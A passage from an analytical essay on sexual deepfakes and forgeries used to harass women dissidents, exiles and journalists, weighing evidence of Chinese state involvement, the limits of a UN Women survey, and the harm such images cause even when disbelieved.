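
The evidence does not prove a state's role in any of these cases to the standard of a criminal court. The Canadian assessment is the strongest, because analysts found accounts that had previously taken part in campaigns against the Dalai Lama and candidates in the 2024 US elections. An imitator could copy Spamouflage's style or leave stray Chinese characters in an English post, but would have found it much harder to get its old accounts. The passport number on the website also suggests an official source, although criminals trade such data too.

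The Bureau claims that Western institutions do not dispute who was responsible for the images of Harth. But the investigations it cites, by OpenAI and American prosecutors, came before the images. They show that Chinese police operators had attacked her organisation, which makes it likely that the same people made the images.

The evidence about the Hong Kong exiles is weaker. An internet address in Hong Kong shows little about who sent an email, because anyone can route one through another country. The Hong Kong authorities denied sending the earlier bounty letters, while British ministers described the letters as transnational repression, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Since the Hong Kong police had published the rewards, any sympathiser could have copied them into a letter.

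Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that official bounties and violent language in state media invite others to harass exiles. If volunteers respond, the state gets the effect of a forgery campaign without having to employ forgers. Human Rights Watch contrasts Lau's case with a 2024 case in which anonymous accounts posted threats and sexual remarks about the 16-year-old daughter of Deng Yuwen, a critic in the United States. It says investigators traced those posts to China's security agencies.

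Four women in Canada, Britain, Germany and Italy told Newsweek they were certain their attackers came from China. They said the abuse increased when they published reports or when sensitive anniversaries approached. That pattern fits a state campaign, but nationalist volunteers could also time their attacks to reports and anniversaries.

### A survey of 641 women

UN Women, the United Nations agency for gender equality, commissioned a survey of online violence against women in public life. Two papers titled *Tipping point* (Posetti, Hellmueller and colleagues, 2025; Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) analyse answers collected between August and November 2025 from 641 women in 119 countries, including journalists, activists and writers on human rights.

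| Experience | Share of women who answered |
|---|---|
| Online violence in the course of their work | 70% |
| Online violence that, to their knowledge, involved AI | 24% |
| Someone shared their personal images without consent | 12% |
| Deepfakes or manipulated images of them | 6% |
| Censored themselves on social media because of online violence | 41% |
| Censored themselves at work because of it | 19% |
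| Abuse, harassment or attacks offline that they linked to it | 41% |

In the survey, unwanted sharing of personal images was twice as common as deepfakes, so compromising material was still the larger problem for these women, unless some of them counted fakes in both groups. Four times as many women reported abuse involving AI as reported deepfakes. Some of that abuse may have been AI-written text, but the women usually could not tell whether a model wrote an insult.

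Posetti and colleagues state that their results are not generalizable. They approached suitable people through UN Women, UNESCO, a journalists' organisation and their partners, and those people passed the survey on. Women who have suffered abuse have more reason to answer such a survey. If only 2 per cent of women in these professions had been the subject of a deepfake, but those women were three times as likely to respond as the others, they would make up almost 6 per cent of respondents (six in every 104).

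The survey may also understate the abuse, because women who left journalism or activism after an attack may no longer be on the mailing lists, and frightened women may not answer. It was available only in Arabic, English, French, Portuguese and Spanish, which excluded Tibetans, Uyghurs and mainland Chinese exiles who spoke none of these languages.

Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. The share of women journalists who linked offline attacks to online abuse rose from 20 per cent in a 2020 survey to 42 per cent, and the share who self-censored on social media rose from 30 to 45 per cent. Posetti and colleagues found both differences statistically significant, but their test assumes two separate random samples. These samples were not random, and the researchers invited some of the 2020 participants back. A real increase is plausible, but a change in who answered could account for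 some of the difference.

The survey also cannot show how much of the abuse came from states. Neither report analyses the attackers, though the researchers promised to do so later, and targets of anonymous abuse often could not have identified them. Respondents blame the far right in France and right-wing groups in India for the two incidents they describe in most detail, and members of those groups may not have needed instructions from any government.

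Researchers could use the same answers to compare self-censorship between women targeted with deepfakes and women who faced other kinds of abuse. But 6 per cent of 641 is only about 38 women. Even if they were a random sample, a result of 41 per cent would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so the comparison could detect only a very large difference.

### Harm when nobody believes the picture

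In January 2026, strangers and friends told Kylie Brewer, who posts on TikTok, that someone was circulating nude pictures of her. One friend said they looked fake. 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt* takes its title from her reaction. No state was involved, as far as anyone knows, but her experience is fairly good evidence that a forgery can hurt its target even when it isn't believed.

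Ayyub reacted similarly. She knew the video was false, but she froze after a few frames, before the worst of the abuse on Twitter. In *Nonconsensual AI deepfakes are hurting adult content creators* (2026), ISD researcher Anne Craanen uses the term "embodied harms" for physical and psychological damage from images that exist only online. A forged business letter that accuses someone of fraud may make her angry or worried, but it doesn't harm her in this way, because she doesn't have to look at strangers using her body.

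A sexual image can have its intended effect even if only the target sees it, so distributing it takes almost no effort. The accounts that harassed Ni only had to tag her, whereas in 1970 the FBI needed a newspaper columnist to spread its rumour about Jean Seberg.

Whether people believe a forgery still matters, because targets worry about what others might think. Lau said the pictures "look very real", so she did not know which neighbours believed them. Bitter Winter describes the same images as crude pasting. Both judgements may be sincere, since a stranger looks for a bad join at the neck while the woman in the picture sees her own face. The forgery therefore only has to be good enough to make the target fear that someone else will believe it. A crude cartoon would also be humiliating, but she would not have to wonder whether the neighbours thought it was a photograph.

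The letters also gave Lau reasons to be afraid that didn't depend on whether anyone believed the pictures. The sender knew one of her addresses, strangers might turn up there, and there was already a bounty on her. She might have reacted differently to the pictures without the bounty and the address, and nobody can separate the effects of these causes using one case. The same is true of Zhang, whose attackers published her passport number as well as the explicit images.

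Forgeries can also harm their targets when recipients don't believe them. Bitter Winter describes victims who had to reassure their employers that they had not written the obscene material. An employer may believe the denial and still find the employee troublesome. The Stasi's photomontages in Pankow caused unease in the parish even though the pastor had evidently recognised them as an attack.

Plausibility matters far more when relatives or neighbours might become violent. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, told The Fuller Project about a woman in Saudi Arabia who received death threats after government hackers stole and published a photograph of her. It showed her in a hot tub among women at home, wearing a bathing suit and with her hair uncovered. The photograph was real, but a convincing fake might have had the same result, while an obvious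 fake might have done her much less harm.

### Targets who carried on

Ayyub, Zhang, Harth and Lau all still work or speak in public. Several of the attacks also drew attention to the attackers. The Maidenhead letters brought Lau national press coverage and the support of her MP, who called for sanctions on Chinese officials. The fake videos of the Canadian commentator helped officials expose the campaign. In 2026 Spamouflage used AI images and more than 100 accounts against Penpa Tsering, the re-elected leader of the Tibetan exiles, but drew almost no reaction from real users, according to Human Rights in China.

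But journalists find the women who carry on much more easily than the ones who give up. Zang Xihong, a Canadian commentator who writes as Sheng Xue, received explicit fakes, and a police officer told her that he could do nothing because she was an adult. She told Newsweek that the harassment works and is one reason there are relatively few female Chinese dissidents. Her claim is almost impossible to check because it concerns women who never became known. It still deserves some weight, since Zang knows the movement and has no obvious reason to exaggerate her attackers' success.

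Methods without AI have worked about as well. Lau claims that after the bounty letters, the police asked her to stop any activity likely to put her at risk and to avoid public gatherings. The force would neither confirm nor deny this. If her account is right, the letters led the British police to ask her to do what the sender probably wanted. Her case may not be unusual. In the UN Women survey, 24 per cent of the women who went to the police said officers made them feel responsible for protecting themselves, for example by leaving social media or avoiding controversial subjects.

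According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), attackers also used text posts from fake accounts to accuse Deng Yuwen of plagiarism and his daughter of using drugs. Mariam Al Khawaja, a Bahraini activist in exile, faced online rumours that she was promiscuous and had had an abortion. Nobody has compared the effects of such rumours with those of images on similar people, so the claim that AI made the harassment worse rests on the targets' own accounts. Lau has experienced both and described the sexual letters as an escalation.

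### What the forgers needed

Making a sexual fake used to take skill or people. Nathalie Vogel, an intelligence specialist, told Newsweek that the Stasi kept a collection of look-alikes for filming compromising scenes. AI has almost completely removed the need for either. According to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation, "nudify" apps now make a fake nude from an ordinary photograph within seconds. Activists can hardly avoid having photographs online.

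The forgers needed few private facts and got some of them wrong. Lau no longer lived at the address in the letters, and the address on the poster about Hui's wife had no connection with the family. An informer or a hacked phone would have supplied more accurate addresses. But the neighbours in Maidenhead still knew Lau, and Hui's employer still received the poster. The FBI's letter to the husband in St Louis would have failed if it had named the wrong woman, because it worked only if he believed it. Sexual images depend much less on accurate information about the target's life.

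To reach the right people, the senders needed a list of addresses and postage, or an account on X. Platforms could make it harder to use accounts this way, but X's system let the pictures of Ni through until a newspaper intervened. A state acting abroad also runs little legal risk. Police had made no arrests over the Maidenhead letters by December 2025, and only a tenth of the women in the UN Women survey who reported abuse to the police said it led to charges.

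Private harassers have the same tools as states. In about two weeks around the start of 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated about three million sexualised images. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes a woman with strong political opinions who opened the replies on her X profile in early 2026 and found fake nudes of herself from many different accounts. Nothing connects those accounts to a government. If a state had sent her the same pictures, it would have been hard to distinguish from the other harassers, so widely available image generators help states hide their involvement as well as forge images.

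Because fakes now take little work to make, it is also easier to attack people who matter less to the state. A Stasi officer had to justify the staff in his plan, so he had reason to choose prominent targets. An operator with an image generator can fake pictures of a minor activist, or of a critic's wife or teenage daughter, in a few minutes.
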